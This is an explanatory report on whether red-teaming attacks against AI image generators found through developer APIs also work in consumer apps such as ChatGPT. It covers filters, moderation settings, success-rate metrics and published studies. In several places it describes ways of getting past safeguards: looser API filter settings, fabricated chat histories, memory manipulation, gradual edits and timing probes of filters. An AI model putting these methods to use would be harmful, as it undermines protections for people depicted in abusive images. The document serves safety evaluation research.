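# Do attacks on AI image generators through developer APIs also work in consumer apps?

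## How an image request travels through an API and through an app

AI image generators turn a written description into a picture. OpenAI's GPT Image models, used in ChatGPT, and Google's Nano Banana models, used in Gemini, are among the best known. Their makers forbid certain pictures, such as gore, sexual imagery and faked compromising scenes of real people, and put checks around the models that are meant to block them. Researchers test these checks by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming.

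Most of that research uses the API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a provider's model, usually for a fee per request. Most of the public uses a consumer app, meaning the provider's own chat website or mobile app, through an account. Other companies also build third-party apps on a provider's API. The deployment layer is everything the provider places around a model, including filters, hidden instructions, prompt rewriting and account checks. This layer can differ between routes even when the model is the same.

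OpenAI reported a volume of 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November. Two months earlier, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gave a figure of more than 3 billion for ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI didn't break down either figure by route, so the share that comes from people typing into the app is unknown. *PC2* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on image generation in ChatGPT, cites about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users by October 2025, though not all of them make images.

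### From a program to the image model

OpenAI gives developers a harmless example request, a picture of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. A developer who wants this picture writes a few lines of code containing the prompt, the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the developer's account. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Image generation*, describes two interfaces to choose from, the Image API and the Responses API.

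With the Image API, the program specifies the image model by name. An automatic input filter checks the prompt before the model generates the picture, and an output filter checks the result. The API then returns the picture as a long string of characters, which the program decodes and saves. The developer can leave the filtering at its standard strength or choose a less restrictive setting. If a filter blocks the request, the program receives an error. The error may include the stage where the block happened and a broad category such as violence, but it omits the filter's internal scores.

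With the Responses API, a language model such as GPT-6.2 Astra receives the program's request, rewrites the prompt and calls the image model as a tool. OpenAI has published a rewritten version of the cat and otter prompt. It specifies that the otter has the scarf, which the original wording left unclear. It also makes both animals cute and friendly and asks for a heartwarming style, which the developer had not requested.

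The developer can read this rewritten prompt in the response. The Image API doesn't show a rewritten prompt for current models; OpenAI's API reference lists that field only for DALL·E 3, an older model. "An attack through the API" can therefore mean an attack on an image model and its filters, or on a language model, an image model and filters working together. A result from one setup may not hold in the other.

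### From a person to the image model

When a person types the same sentence into ChatGPT, a language model again receives it first, but here OpenAI has chosen the model and written its hidden instructions. The model can also use the earlier conversation. It may refuse the request or rewrite it before calling the image model. Choi and colleagues describe the chat models in ChatGPT as an interface to a separate image model, interpreting the prompt, inspecting the picture and delivering it to the user. They also say that web platforms often have further opaque layers that API access lacks.

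OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the previous model generation, lists the checks in order. Before a request reaches the image model, language models check it against OpenAI's policy and refuse it if it breaks the rules. A monitor, which is another model trained to reason about text and pictures, then examines everything going into the image model. If the user uploads a photo to edit, the safeguards assess the photo and the instruction together, because each may be harmless on its own. The monitor also examines the finished picture before the user sees it. A harmless request should pass all these checks without the user noticing.

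A language model that processes the request before the image generator can change how many forbidden images reach the filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images in two modes of the product, with some runs repeated in the second mode to collect enough failures. In instant mode, 22.0% of the generated images broke the rules before any blocking. In thinking mode, which uses a reasoning model, 6.7% did, because OpenAI had trained that model to turn hostile requests into safe ones. After filtering, the two modes were almost equal, with 99.1% and 99.2% of images either harmless or blocked. A test that measured only the unfiltered images would therefore show a threefold difference between the modes, although users would see almost none.

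Apps can also have other protections. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested the text answers of four chatbots, three of them through both the API and the app. They describe the API as a vendor's thinnest deployment and the app as its full one, where the vendor can add filters, hidden instructions and age checks tied to a logged-in account. Providers vary widely in how much they use these options.

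Some people reach the API through a third-party app. One such app is Higgsfield AI, which serves people working in film and advertising and whose head of product appears in OpenAI's September announcement as an early customer. Its users get whatever protections OpenAI applies to the API, plus any that Higgsfield adds. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that companies like Higgsfield send a coded identifier for each end user with every request.

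### What counts as a success

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or product to produce what its rules forbid. A prompt that gets past a filter but produces a harmless picture doesn't count. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to cause trouble. Of those sent to the larger model, Sunburst, 77.0% ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09%, the only successful attacks, produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen.

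A person or a model has to judge which pictures break the rules. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used a model and took the consensus of ten judgements.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that yield forbidden content. It depends heavily on what the researcher counts as an attempt. Suppose a tester holds five conversations with an image generator, sends four prompts in each and gets three images from every prompt, for a total of 60 images. Six of the images break the rules, and they come from four prompts in three of the conversations.

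| One attempt is | Attempts | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| one image | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| one prompt with three draws | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| one whole conversation | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The pictures are the same in every row. All three ways of counting are in use: OpenAI counted single images for Images 2.0, *RISE* (2026) counts a prompt as successful if at least one of three images passes the judge's threshold, and Steel and colleagues count a conversation of several turns as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many red-teaming conclusions rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

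A comparison of API and app can mislead if one route gets more draws than the other. Suppose each draw has an independent 10% chance of producing a forbidden picture on both routes. The chance of at least one success in three draws is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A researcher who takes three draws through the API but only one in the app would expect success rates of 27% and 10%, and might attribute the 17-point difference to the app's safeguards when it comes entirely from the extra draws.

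### Why researchers work through APIs

Much of the reason is labour. *RISE* allows 2,500 calls to the target model in each run of its attack search. A person typing one prompt a minute into a chat window would need about 42 hours to match that, while a program can run unattended. The cost is modest. OpenAI bills images by the token, at $30 per million output tokens, so an 824-token image costs about 2.5 cents and 2,500 images cost roughly $62, plus a small charge for the prompts.

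Account limits are also less restrictive through the API. A chat app typically limits each account to a number of images suited to one person's use. The API has quotas and rate limits too, but it is designed for bulk work.

The API also lets the tester control the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises developers changing models to follow something much like an experimental protocol, keeping the prompt, reference images, size and quality the same for the first comparison, then changing one setting at a time and repeating each request. Identical settings can still produce different pictures because generation involves chance, but they let a researcher repeat a test under known conditions.

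The most important difference is that a developer chooses the model, by specifying gpt-image-2.6-flare or gpt-image-2.6-sunburst in the request, while a person using a chat app may have no comparable control. Steel and colleagues tested a text model called GPT-5.3-chat through OpenAI's API, but found that the ChatGPT app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5. They therefore could not tell whether the app's added protections or the change of model explained the difference in their results.

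Even named versions get replaced and shut down. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, 2.5 in September and 2.6 in November, and it has shut down every GPT Image model older than GPT-Image-2. That includes gpt-image-1, which Choi and colleagues attacked in November 2025, so nobody can now run their prompts on that model through OpenAI's API to check whether the API and the app would have given the same results.

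### The question in exact terms

Transfer means that an attack found through one route also succeeds through another. The chance that an attack that works through the API also works in the consumer app can be very different from the chance that an attack that works in the app also works through the API.

They also differ from the transfer gap, which is the ASR through the API minus the ASR in the app for the same attacks. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed through the API and 10 succeed in the app, the gap is 10 percentage points. If all 10 app successes are among the 20 API successes, half of the attacks that work through the API also work in the app, and every attack that works in the app also works through the API.

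But suppose only two attacks succeed on both routes. The gap is still 10 points, but only one in ten of the attacks that work through the API also works in the app. That is the same as the app's success rate across all 100 attacks, so knowing that an attack worked through the API would not help a researcher predict whether it works in the app. Readers can distinguish these cases only if a study reports each attack's result on both routes, rather than just two overall success rates.

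## Four views of what an API attack shows

Researchers often report an attack's result for only the API or only the app, so readers interested in the other have to reason from how the two systems work. They can reach four conclusions: that an API attack overstates what an app user could obtain, that it also works in the app, that it matters whether or not it works there, or that only a test of the app can show what the app will do.

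### The app has more protection

One view is that API results should be discounted because a provider can put more checks around its app. Steel and colleagues describe how the provider can screen prompts for jailbreaks there, and stop an answer partway through or block it entirely. An attack that works through the API may therefore have passed fewer checks than it would face in the app.

In the app, a provider can also connect requests to a person. A logged-in account keeps earlier conversations, so the provider can review a series of suspicious requests together. A bare API request comes without that history. If it comes from a third-party app, the provider may see only the API key of the company that runs the app, since OpenAI doesn't require companies to identify their end users.

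Attacks also adapt to the setup they were developed on. In *RISE*'s experiments, automated attackers that learned against a lenient filter had almost no success against a stricter one, even though the image model was the same. If an app's filters are stricter than the API's, attacks developed through the API could fail in the same way. Failure is more likely for attacks that researchers find using OpenAI's less restrictive API setting.

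OpenAI has made part of this argument in public. In June 2026 it told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that it has multiple layers of protection for images and combines automated systems with human review to find and block harmful material. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT and did not compare it with the API. Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, had just got ChatGPT itself to produce gory and sexualised pictures, which made the argument harder to defend. As the security company Malwarebytes pointed out, none of the checks in OpenAI's safety documentation had stopped the prompt.

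The number of layers matters less than how differently they work, because a prompt that fools the API's filter will usually fool the app's extra filter if the two are similar. Providers also have a commercial reason not to make the app too strict. Steel and colleagues observe that a product that refuses too often loses users to its competitors, while a chatbot that harms someone rarely loses a customer as a result.

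### Both routes share a model

The opposite view is that the most important weaknesses are in the model, which is the same in the API and the consumer app. Training stores a model's tendency to refuse in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so every product built on the model, including a chat app, inherits that tendency and any gaps in it. Steel and colleagues cite two findings about text models that explain why training leaves gaps. One is a proof that a long enough hostile prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. The other is that safety training mainly shapes the opening words of an answer and fails when a user keeps pushing over several turns.

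Many people assume that results obtained through an API also hold in consumer apps. Wang, Baumann and colleagues dispute this in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). They describe it as a key assumption behind benchmark scores, the test results that companies publish with new models. Testers usually obtain these scores through APIs, and readers then apply them to the chatbots they use.

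Some attacks work across companies. Mindgard found that a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). If an attack carries over from one company's chatbot to another's, it seems likely to carry over from one company's API to its own app, which is a smaller change. But this is only an analogy, based on a single attack that made the news because it worked. Nobody knows how many other attacks Mindgard or anyone else tried on a second chatbot without success.

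The app might even be easier to attack than the API, for three reasons:

- **Long conversations.** A person in a chat can approach a forbidden picture gradually, through edits that each look harmless, whereas many API tests send a single prompt. But a program can hold a conversation too, as Steel and colleagues' did, so this is a weakness of single-prompt tests and not of API tests in general.
- **Helpful rewriting.** The language model in front of the image model adds details nobody requested, as it did with the cat and the otter. In the case the BBC reported, Mindgard's prompt did not specify the subject of the pictures, so a filter that read only the user's words would have had little to catch. OpenAI's monitor, which examines everything that goes into the image model, should in principle close this gap. The Responses API rewrites prompts too, so the weakness need not be confined to the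 app.
- **A weaker model.** The app may serve a smaller model than the API, as ChatGPT mostly did in Steel and colleagues' audit. A smaller model may be worse at recognising a disguised request. It may also be worse at working out what the disguised request is asking for, in which case it draws something harmless.

### The API is a target in its own right

Steel and colleagues stress that an API is itself a deployed system, while the previous two arguments treat the app as the place where harm happens. Other companies build companion bots, agents and other products on the API, directly or through resellers such as OpenRouter. A jailbreak that works only through the API can still affect those companies and their users.

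Steel and colleagues call the API's safety results the floor for all these products, since a developer can add protections. Developers using OpenAI's image models can also choose the less restrictive filter setting, so the floor for those models is lower than the level of safety measured in a test at the standard setting.

*RISE* similarly treats image APIs as production systems with their own protections. On this view, a forbidden picture from an API is a failure of protections in real use, even if the same attack fails in an app. White Circle, the company behind *RISE*, has a commercial interest in the matter because it advertises testing and security for image generators in *AI Safety for Creative Tools*.

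Automation strengthens the argument because an attacker who writes a program can tolerate a low success rate. If 1% of attempts succeed, 2,500 attempts yield about 25 forbidden pictures, at a modest cost and without anyone typing the requests.

Choi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that many abusers attack through the API. API access often requires a company to verify its organisation, while anyone can open a chat app for little or no money. They therefore consider the public interface the most practical place to attack. Verification is less of an obstacle for users of a third-party app, because the app's developer has already completed it.

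Some products have no API to test. *RISE* left out Midjourney because it offers no public API suitable for controlled tests, and Meta AI had no public API when Steel and colleagues audited it. Where there is an API, a researcher who defends API tests on these grounds can draw conclusions only about the API's customers and the people who use their products, so a headline about what ChatGPT or Gemini users can generate needs other evidence.

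### The app needs its own test

Three groups of researchers argue for testing consumer products directly, each for a different reason.

Steel and colleagues, at McGill University in Montreal, focus on responsibility. In their view, the whole product, including the provider's choice of model, protects the user. An engineer may care whether ChatGPT is safer because of a filter or a smaller model, but the user gets the same protection either way. The law is moving in this direction. The EU's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, both focus on the deployed system and treat the model as one component. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced by the government in June 2026, would impose safety duties on consumer chatbot services. A regulator enforcing such a law would need results for the product itself, even if an API test could have predicted them well.

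Wang and colleagues, at Stanford, use the term context validity for whether a result from one setting holds in another. In a consumer app, the provider may choose among several models, retrieve documents, apply rules about tools, personalise the answer and process it further. Outsiders can't inspect these steps or switch them off one at a time, and Wang and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by adjusting API settings. They conclude that an API result describes the API configuration the researcher tested, and that a claim about the app needs its own evidence.

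Their data come from text benchmarks on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and social bias, not from attacks. A chat window that makes a model slightly less accurate could make it more or less cautious about forbidden images. The general argument about measurement still applies to attacks, but the size and direction of the differences they found may not.

Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker is a member of the public who uses a chat interface and sees either a refusal or a picture, with no explanation of what the filters did. They consider web platforms the most representative place to study such attackers, partly because of the additional layers there. However, a determined attacker could use both web platforms and APIs, so a realistic test would sometimes use both.

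None of the three groups claims that an API result reveals nothing about the app. Wang and colleagues accept that API tests are useful evidence about a model under controlled conditions. Steel and colleagues quote another chatbot audit, in which Kirgis and colleagues concluded that API tests alone are not enough to establish how chatbots affect people in practice. Such tests can still be informative. When the same model draws both pictures, an attack's success through the API is probably some evidence about its chances in the app. The more modest claim that nobody should assume how the two results are related is enough to justify testing the app.

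Wang and colleagues describe direct tests of chat interfaces as brittle and hard to reproduce, and warn that providers' terms of service may restrict the automation these tests need.

### Which views are compatible

Some simple algebra shows where these positions conflict. Let *a* be the ASR through the API. Let *c* be the share of those successful attacks that fail in the app, and *n* the share of all attacks that fail through the API but succeed in the app. Then:

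ASR in the app = *a*(1 − *c*) + *n*

transfer gap = *ac* − *n*

People who expect the app to be safer expect a large *c* and a small *n*, while those who expect attacks to carry over expect a small *c*. If the app is easier to attack, *n* is larger than *ac* and the gap is negative.

Suppose that 20% of attacks succeed through the API, that half of these fail in the app, and that another 4% of all attacks succeed only in the app. The ASR in the app is then 14%, a gap of 6 percentage points. The app is safer, but half of the attacks that work through the API also work in the app. Someone who stresses the app's protections and someone who stresses the shared model could both accept these numbers, and would disagree only once they commit to a value for *c* or *n*.

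Both quantities depend on the kind of attack. An attack that exploits a gap in the image model's training can work wherever the provider uses that model, unless another check catches it. An attack that barely gets past a particular filter may fail once the provider tightens that filter. Chance also matters, because a prompt that produces a forbidden picture one time in ten will usually fail on the next try, even through the same API. Some attacks that fail in the app may therefore fail by chance, not because the app is better protected.

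The argument that the API is a target in its own right concerns only *a*, so it is compatible with any values of *c* and *n*. The modest case for direct testing is also compatible with any values, because researchers would use a direct test to find them.

The strong claim that neither route predicts the other is much harder to meet. It requires attacks that succeed through the API to be no more likely to work in the app than attacks that fail through the API, or in symbols, 1 − *c* = *n*/(1 − *a*). In the example, the API successes have a 50% chance of working in the app, compared with 5% (4 out of 80) for the API failures, so the API result is a strong predictor even though the two overall rates differ. If the strong claim were true, it would contradict the belief that attacks carry over because of a shared model. The app could still be safer, since its ASR could be lower even if different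 attacks succeeded there.

### The points in dispute

One view is that whether an API attack also works in the app depends on where the protection is. If most of it comes from the model's training or from filters that the API and the app share, attacks should usually work in the app too. If it comes from filters and account checks that exist only in the app, API results should overstate the risk in the app. The answer can differ between providers, and between kinds of forbidden image at the same provider.

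Views differ on whether attacks succeed more often through APIs or in consumer apps, and on how large the gap is. An average gap can also hide differences between types of content. An app that blocks nearly all nudity but no political fakes could have the same overall gap as one that blocks half of each.

**Whether the gap is stable.** A researcher can use last year's gap between API and app results to interpret this year's API results only if the gap lasts. Providers change the models and filters in both the API and the app, sometimes in response to publicity. OpenAI, for example, added safeguards after the BBC contacted it. Steel and colleagues retested Gemini's API after a new release and found it more resistant on some harms and less resistant on others, with little change in the overall rate. They conclude that auditors should test products repeatedly. Some of that testing would be unnecessary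 if the gap were stable.

**Whose harm counts.** A teenager who comes across gore in ChatGPT is at risk from the app, and the API's security has little effect on that risk. A woman whose face appears in a faked sexual image may never have used the app or the API. The harm to her is the same whichever one produced the image, so a well-protected app does not help her if someone can make the image through the API.

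## Which protections differ between the API and the app

In April 2025 OpenAI told developers that gpt-image-1, then new to the API, had the same safety guardrails there as image generation in ChatGPT. It also told them about a setting, unavailable to ChatGPT users, that makes the filtering less restrictive. The statement covered the image model and the safeguards around it, but not the account behind a request, the chat model that may handle the request first, or the instructions that chat model follows.

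OpenAI has since replaced gpt-image-1 several times, but its description of the protections has changed less. The table lists the protections roughly in the order they apply to a request. "Not stated" means OpenAI gives no answer in its image guide for developers or in its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card for Images 2.6, so some details may have changed in November.

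| Protection | ChatGPT | OpenAI's API | What a developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Personal account | Developer's key; OpenAI may require the organisation to verify itself | Nothing |
| Hidden instructions | OpenAI writes them | Responses API: the developer writes instructions. Image API: not stated | Own instructions |
| Refusal before image generation | Language models check the request | Responses API: the chat model can refuse. Image API: not stated | Interface and chat model |
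| Prompt rewriting | Chat model rewrites | Responses API: chat model rewrites, and the developer can read the result. Image API: no rewritten prompt shown for current models | Interface and chat model |
| Input filter | Yes | Yes | Strictness: "auto" or "low" |
| Training of the image model | Shared if the model is the same | Shared if the model is the same | Choice of image model |
| Output filter | Yes | Yes | Strictness: "auto" or "low" |
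| Later review and suspension | Yes | Not stated separately | Nothing |

The table covers OpenAI only. Google and xAI may divide the work between their apps and APIs in other ways.

### Accounts and hidden instructions

Steel and colleagues pointed out that a chat app's provider can tie age checks to a logged-in account. An API key, however, belongs to a developer. OpenAI may ask the developer's organisation to verify itself before using GPT Image models, but this verification doesn't show how old the users of the developer's product are.

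The API's default filter may partly substitute for knowing users' ages. OpenAI describes "auto" as standard filtering that tries to limit "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content", and it applies to every request on that setting. An app that knows its users' ages could be stricter with a 15-year-old than with an adult. The transfer gap would then differ by age group, and a researcher testing with an adult account would measure only the gap for adults.

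Hidden instructions are harder to compare because providers rarely publish them in full. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) tried to extract them for DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI image model, from both ChatGPT and the API. The two sets were similar. Both ruled out pictures of public figures, but only the API's set encouraged diversity in the pictures. A language model can invent instructions when asked for them, and the API's answers were inconsistent, so the researchers asked several times and compared the results. The small differences between the two sets are weak evidence that OpenAI had written separate rules for ChatGPT and the API.

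### The chat model's part

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the chat model is the first safeguard in both ChatGPT and the API, since it can refuse to start generating an image. Filters on the prompt and the picture come after it. But the card was published in March 2025, a month before developers got gpt-image-1, so it doesn't show whether this also holds for today's Image API, where a program calls the image model directly.

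OpenAI doesn't state whether the language models that check requests for Images 2.5 also check requests sent through the Image API. If they don't, an attack developed through the API would not be tested against a system that can refuse requests until someone tried it in ChatGPT.

Prompt rewriting can also protect people, even though it blocks nothing, because the attacker gets a milder picture than they requested. Villa and colleagues scored 33 hostile English prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted, using OpenAI's own text classifier before and after the chat model rewrote each one. The median toxicity score fell by 84%.

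Rewriting the prompt can also break an attack by accident. Some attacks depend on particular wording, which a chat model may remove when it paraphrases the prompt.

### The filters and their setting

OpenAI's API reference covering the current Images 2.6 models lists two moderation settings, "auto" and the less restrictive "low". OpenAI says it filters all prompts and generated images under its content policy, so "low" doesn't switch the filters off. However, *RISE* describes "low" as much more permissive than "auto" and reports results on it separately.

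OpenAI's guide does not specify which kinds of picture "low" lets through, or whether it loosens the input filter, the output filter or both. At least OpenAI's biological-risk policy for images probably still applies, because it covers all inputs and outputs. OpenAI had asked a bioweapons expert to review pictures from Images 2.0, such as infographics, and introduced the policy in response when the expert judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances.

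A developer makes this choice for everyone who uses their product, so two third-party apps built on the same OpenAI model can have different filters without their users knowing which setting applies.

Given what OpenAI told developers in 2025, "auto" is the natural setting to compare with ChatGPT, but the guide and cards don't equate the two. A test that compares "low" with ChatGPT mixes the effect of the setting with the effect of using the API instead of the app.

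ChatGPT isn't always stricter than the API. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the API had refused a request on "low" that always succeeded in ChatGPT. The developer had asked for six pictures and received only an error. One complaint can't establish a pattern, and the filters may not be the cause, since ChatGPT's chat model could have rewritten the prompt into something the same filter would accept. The post also describes requests that return fewer pictures than the developer requested, with no error for the missing ones. A researcher who counts only the pictures returned could miss those blocks.

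### How much one missing filter could matter

In its test of Images 2.0, OpenAI measured how many forbidden pictures a check on the prompt would catch, how many a check on the picture would catch, and how many would escape both. Subtraction gives the number that would reach a user if the API or the app lacked one of the checks.

| Checks in place | Forbidden pictures shown, instant mode (of 3,112) | Forbidden pictures shown, thinking mode (of 6,944) |
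|---|---|---|
| Both | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |
| Picture check only | 87 (2.8%) | 107 (1.5%) |
| Prompt check only | 156 (5.0%) | 242 (3.5%) |

In instant mode, removing the prompt check would roughly triple the number of forbidden pictures that users see, and removing the picture check would raise it nearly sixfold. These figures come from a fixed set of prompts, so an attacker who adapted to the remaining check would probably get more forbidden pictures through.

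The two checks also overlap less than one might expect. In instant mode, 27 pictures escaped both, only somewhat more than the 20 or so expected if their misses were unrelated. A second check can therefore be worth having even when the first catches most of what it should, which supports the view that an app's extra protections will stop some API attacks.

The effect of a looser filter also depends on the kind of picture. In OpenAI's test of Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of hostile prompts for sexual images. They blocked only 9.2% of those for political images, because 90.4% produced a harmless picture anyway.

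If either the API or ChatGPT removed all of this blocking and changed nothing else, at most about 90% of the same sexual requests could produce a forbidden picture, compared with about 10% of the political ones. The true figures would be lower, since some blocked prompts would have produced harmless pictures. Even so, a difference in filtering between the API and ChatGPT could create a much larger gap in how often attacks succeed for sexual images than for political ones.

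OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran that test through the API or the app, or which moderation setting it used. The card uses the models' API names but describes the outcome as what a user would see.

### Training and later review

The API and the app are most likely to share the protections that come from the image model's training. OpenAI filtered the training data for Images 2.5 to reduce harmful material, including explicit content. A model trained on few examples of something may draw it badly through either route, and a developer can't change that with API settings, only by choosing another model. One available model is called "chatgpt-image-latest", which suggests that it follows the model in ChatGPT. Using it might remove one difference between the routes, but the API would still lack ChatGPT's chat model and instructions.

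OpenAI can still act against an account after delivering a picture. For biological misuse, it combines AI models with human reviewers to look for repeated abuse, and it sometimes suspends accounts. The card for Images 2.5 describes this review without distinguishing between ChatGPT and the API. According to the card, OpenAI also adds Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark to pictures made through ChatGPT, Codex and the API, so using the API does not avoid the watermark.

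Suspension has little effect on a test of a single prompt, but it could seriously hinder an attack that needs hundreds of attempts, because the account may be suspended before the attack finishes. A person who loses a ChatGPT account can try to open another. If a developer's API key stops working, a whole third-party app may go offline, including for customers who did nothing wrong, which gives the developer a reason to police its own users.

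### What is known about Google's layers

*RISE* describes the API for Google's Nano Banana 2 in much the same terms as OpenAI's, with filters on the prompt, filters on the picture, and a model that Google trained to avoid forbidden content. This description comes from outside Google and covers the API, so it doesn't establish whether the Gemini app uses the same filters or applies them as strictly.

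Google's image models may also change prompts to make the pictures safer. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 evaluation of seven AI models, found that Nano Banana Pro did this, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tended either to block a request or to produce something highly toxic. On a benchmark of risky prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's.

Whether an attack on the API also works in the app depends partly on where the softening happens. If Google has built it into the image model, the Gemini app and the API should share it. If a separate language model rewrites the prompt first, Google could use different language models for the app and the API, or skip this step in one of them.

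### Inferring filters from response times

Outsiders sometimes try to work out a provider's unpublished filters. Villa and colleagues did this for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 by measuring how long each system took to reject a request. Generating an image takes several seconds, so a rejection that arrives sooner must come from a check on the prompt, while a later one probably comes from a check on the finished image.

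DALL·E 2 rejected 25 test words within a quarter of a second every time. It also rejected slightly altered versions of the words, but took longer. Villa and colleagues concluded that DALL·E 2 first compared the prompt with a list of banned words and then applied a slower filter.

Researchers sent more than 3,000 requests to DALL·E 3 through the API. Most rejections came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, just after the most common arrival time for successful pictures. This suggests that a filter checks the picture after it is generated.

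ChatGPT leaked more information because its server sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser as the chat model wrote it, although the page never displayed it. This let Villa and colleagues time the prompt rewriting and the image generation separately. Across 362 measurements with harmless prompts, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with five errors. In the 40 error messages they then collected, those about content policy came before the cutoff and another kind came only after it, which again suggested one check on the text and another on the image. They reported the leak to OpenAI, which acknowledged it.

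Timing can reveal that a check exists and roughly where it sits, but not what it detects or how strict it is. Villa and colleagues, for example, could not determine how DALL·E 2's second filter worked. Timing also can't establish whether two routes share a filter, because different filters can take equally long and the same filter can slow down when the servers are busy. An output filter may exist even if no late rejections appear, since it may have had nothing to block. Rejection times can't reveal softening, because the system never rejects the prompt.

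Villa and colleagues also used a method better suited to comparing systems. If two systems use the same filter, a text that one blocks should not pass the other. They took 100 rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and gave them to DALL·E 2, which blocked 23, so the filters were different.

A researcher could use the same method to compare an API with an app. They would have to repeat each prompt several times on both, because DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and then accepted it on another try.

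These findings are no longer current, since OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026. Timing is also less necessary for working out the stage at which the API blocked a request, because its error messages can now include that information.

### What API users control

A developer using the Responses API writes the instructions that the chat model receives before any user's message. In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes those instructions, and users can add requests but can't remove OpenAI's instructions. An attacker with a developer account can therefore create conditions that no ChatGPT user could reproduce exactly.

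The developer can also supply the conversation so far. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference for text chatbots. A chat model has no memory between turns, so each new message must be sent with the earlier conversation. A developer using an API can send any history, including answers the model never gave. In a web app, the provider keeps the history and the user can only add the next message.

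Wei and colleagues found that users could get around this restriction by placing an invented conversation inside an ordinary message, which models often treated as real. Combined with other attacks, the technique got ChatGPT to produce forbidden text in up to 97% of cases. The study tested 2024 models that produced text rather than images, so the figure is a poor basis for predicting success against current image generators. The result does show that an API attack can be adapted to an app that lacks the control the attack originally used.

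Developers can also give an attack more chances to succeed per request, because the Image API lets them ask for up to ten pictures at once. ChatGPT's thinking mode can also produce several pictures from one prompt, but the user has no equivalent setting that fixes the number. Counting one request as one attempt on both routes would therefore favour attacks through the API.

A developer can use the Responses API to force the chat model either to edit an existing picture or to generate a new one. In ChatGPT, the model normally selects between the two, so an attack that relies on editing may fail simply because the app generates a new picture instead.

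### What the app adds

ChatGPT's memory and web search give attackers other ways to attack it. CybersecAsia reported that researchers had weakened ChatGPT's image safeguards in early 2026 partly by manipulating its memory. Thinking mode can search the web while preparing an image, so text from outside the conversation can influence the result.

The app also makes repeated editing easy. With Images 2.5, OpenAI added a sketching tool and let users place comments directly on a picture. It also said that earlier changes were more likely to survive later edits, which could help someone work towards a forbidden picture in small steps. OpenAI's monitor should still cover sketches and comments, but it is less clear whether it can detect where a long series of edits is heading.

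Developers can reproduce all of this at least partly. The Responses API supports conversations with repeated edits, and a developer can build a product with its own memory. But developers have to build that product themselves, and most people who test the API don't.

ChatGPT users can now share a picture and the prompt that produced it, so others can run the prompt with their own photos. A jailbreak that works in the app could spread this way to people who don't understand it. Developers using the API don't need such a feature, since their programs can already share prompts.

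### Which differences should affect transfer

An attack developed on the API is less likely to work in ChatGPT if it relied on something ChatGPT doesn't offer. The clearest case is an attack found with the "low" moderation setting, because it may never have been tested against the standard filters. Attacks that use the developer's own instructions or an invented history should also work less well, although Wei and colleagues' results suggest they may not fail completely. An attack from the Image API may also be processed by a chat model for the first time in ChatGPT.

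An API attack is more likely to work in the app when the two share protections. An attack that succeeds through the Responses API with moderation set to "auto", using a single message and no special instructions, has already passed a chat model, prompt rewriting and both filters. ChatGPT adds few other documented obstacles, apart from account checks and whatever OpenAI has put in its hidden instructions. Such an attack is therefore much better evidence of what will work in the app than one that succeeds through the Image API on "low", even if a paper describes both as attacks on the same image model.

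Prompt rewriting could make attacks more or less likely to transfer, because it softens some prompts and makes others more explicit. The choice of chat model could also have either effect. ChatGPT's memory and other context might help an attack or interfere with it. Wang and colleagues could not recreate chatbots' behaviour through API settings, which suggests that such effects are hard to predict from outside.

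The feedback that attackers receive from the API could also help or hinder an attack's transfer to ChatGPT. An automated search can use the API's error messages to adapt its requests to the filter that blocked them. The resulting attack will already suit ChatGPT if the app uses the same filter, but otherwise the search may have made thousands of attempts to get past the wrong one.

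## How often attacks through image APIs succeed

The most careful recent figures come from *RISE*, a study of image APIs by the company White Circle. Its attacks produced explicit nudity for 3% to 13% of prompts on three well-known APIs. Some other kinds of forbidden images were easier to get, but those rates are less reliable.

### What White Circle counted

White Circle attacked Google's Nano Banana 2 and two OpenAI models, GPT-Image-2 and the now-retired DALL·E 3. The main results for GPT-Image-2 use its default filter setting.

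An automated attacker wrote the prompts. One attempt here means one prompt with three draws, and a single forbidden picture makes it a success.

People then checked the pictures, labelling about 1,300 across the whole project as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes, which makes the rates conservative, since some borderline pictures may also break a provider's rules. However, all the annotators came from the team that wrote the paper, and they had no detailed written guidance.

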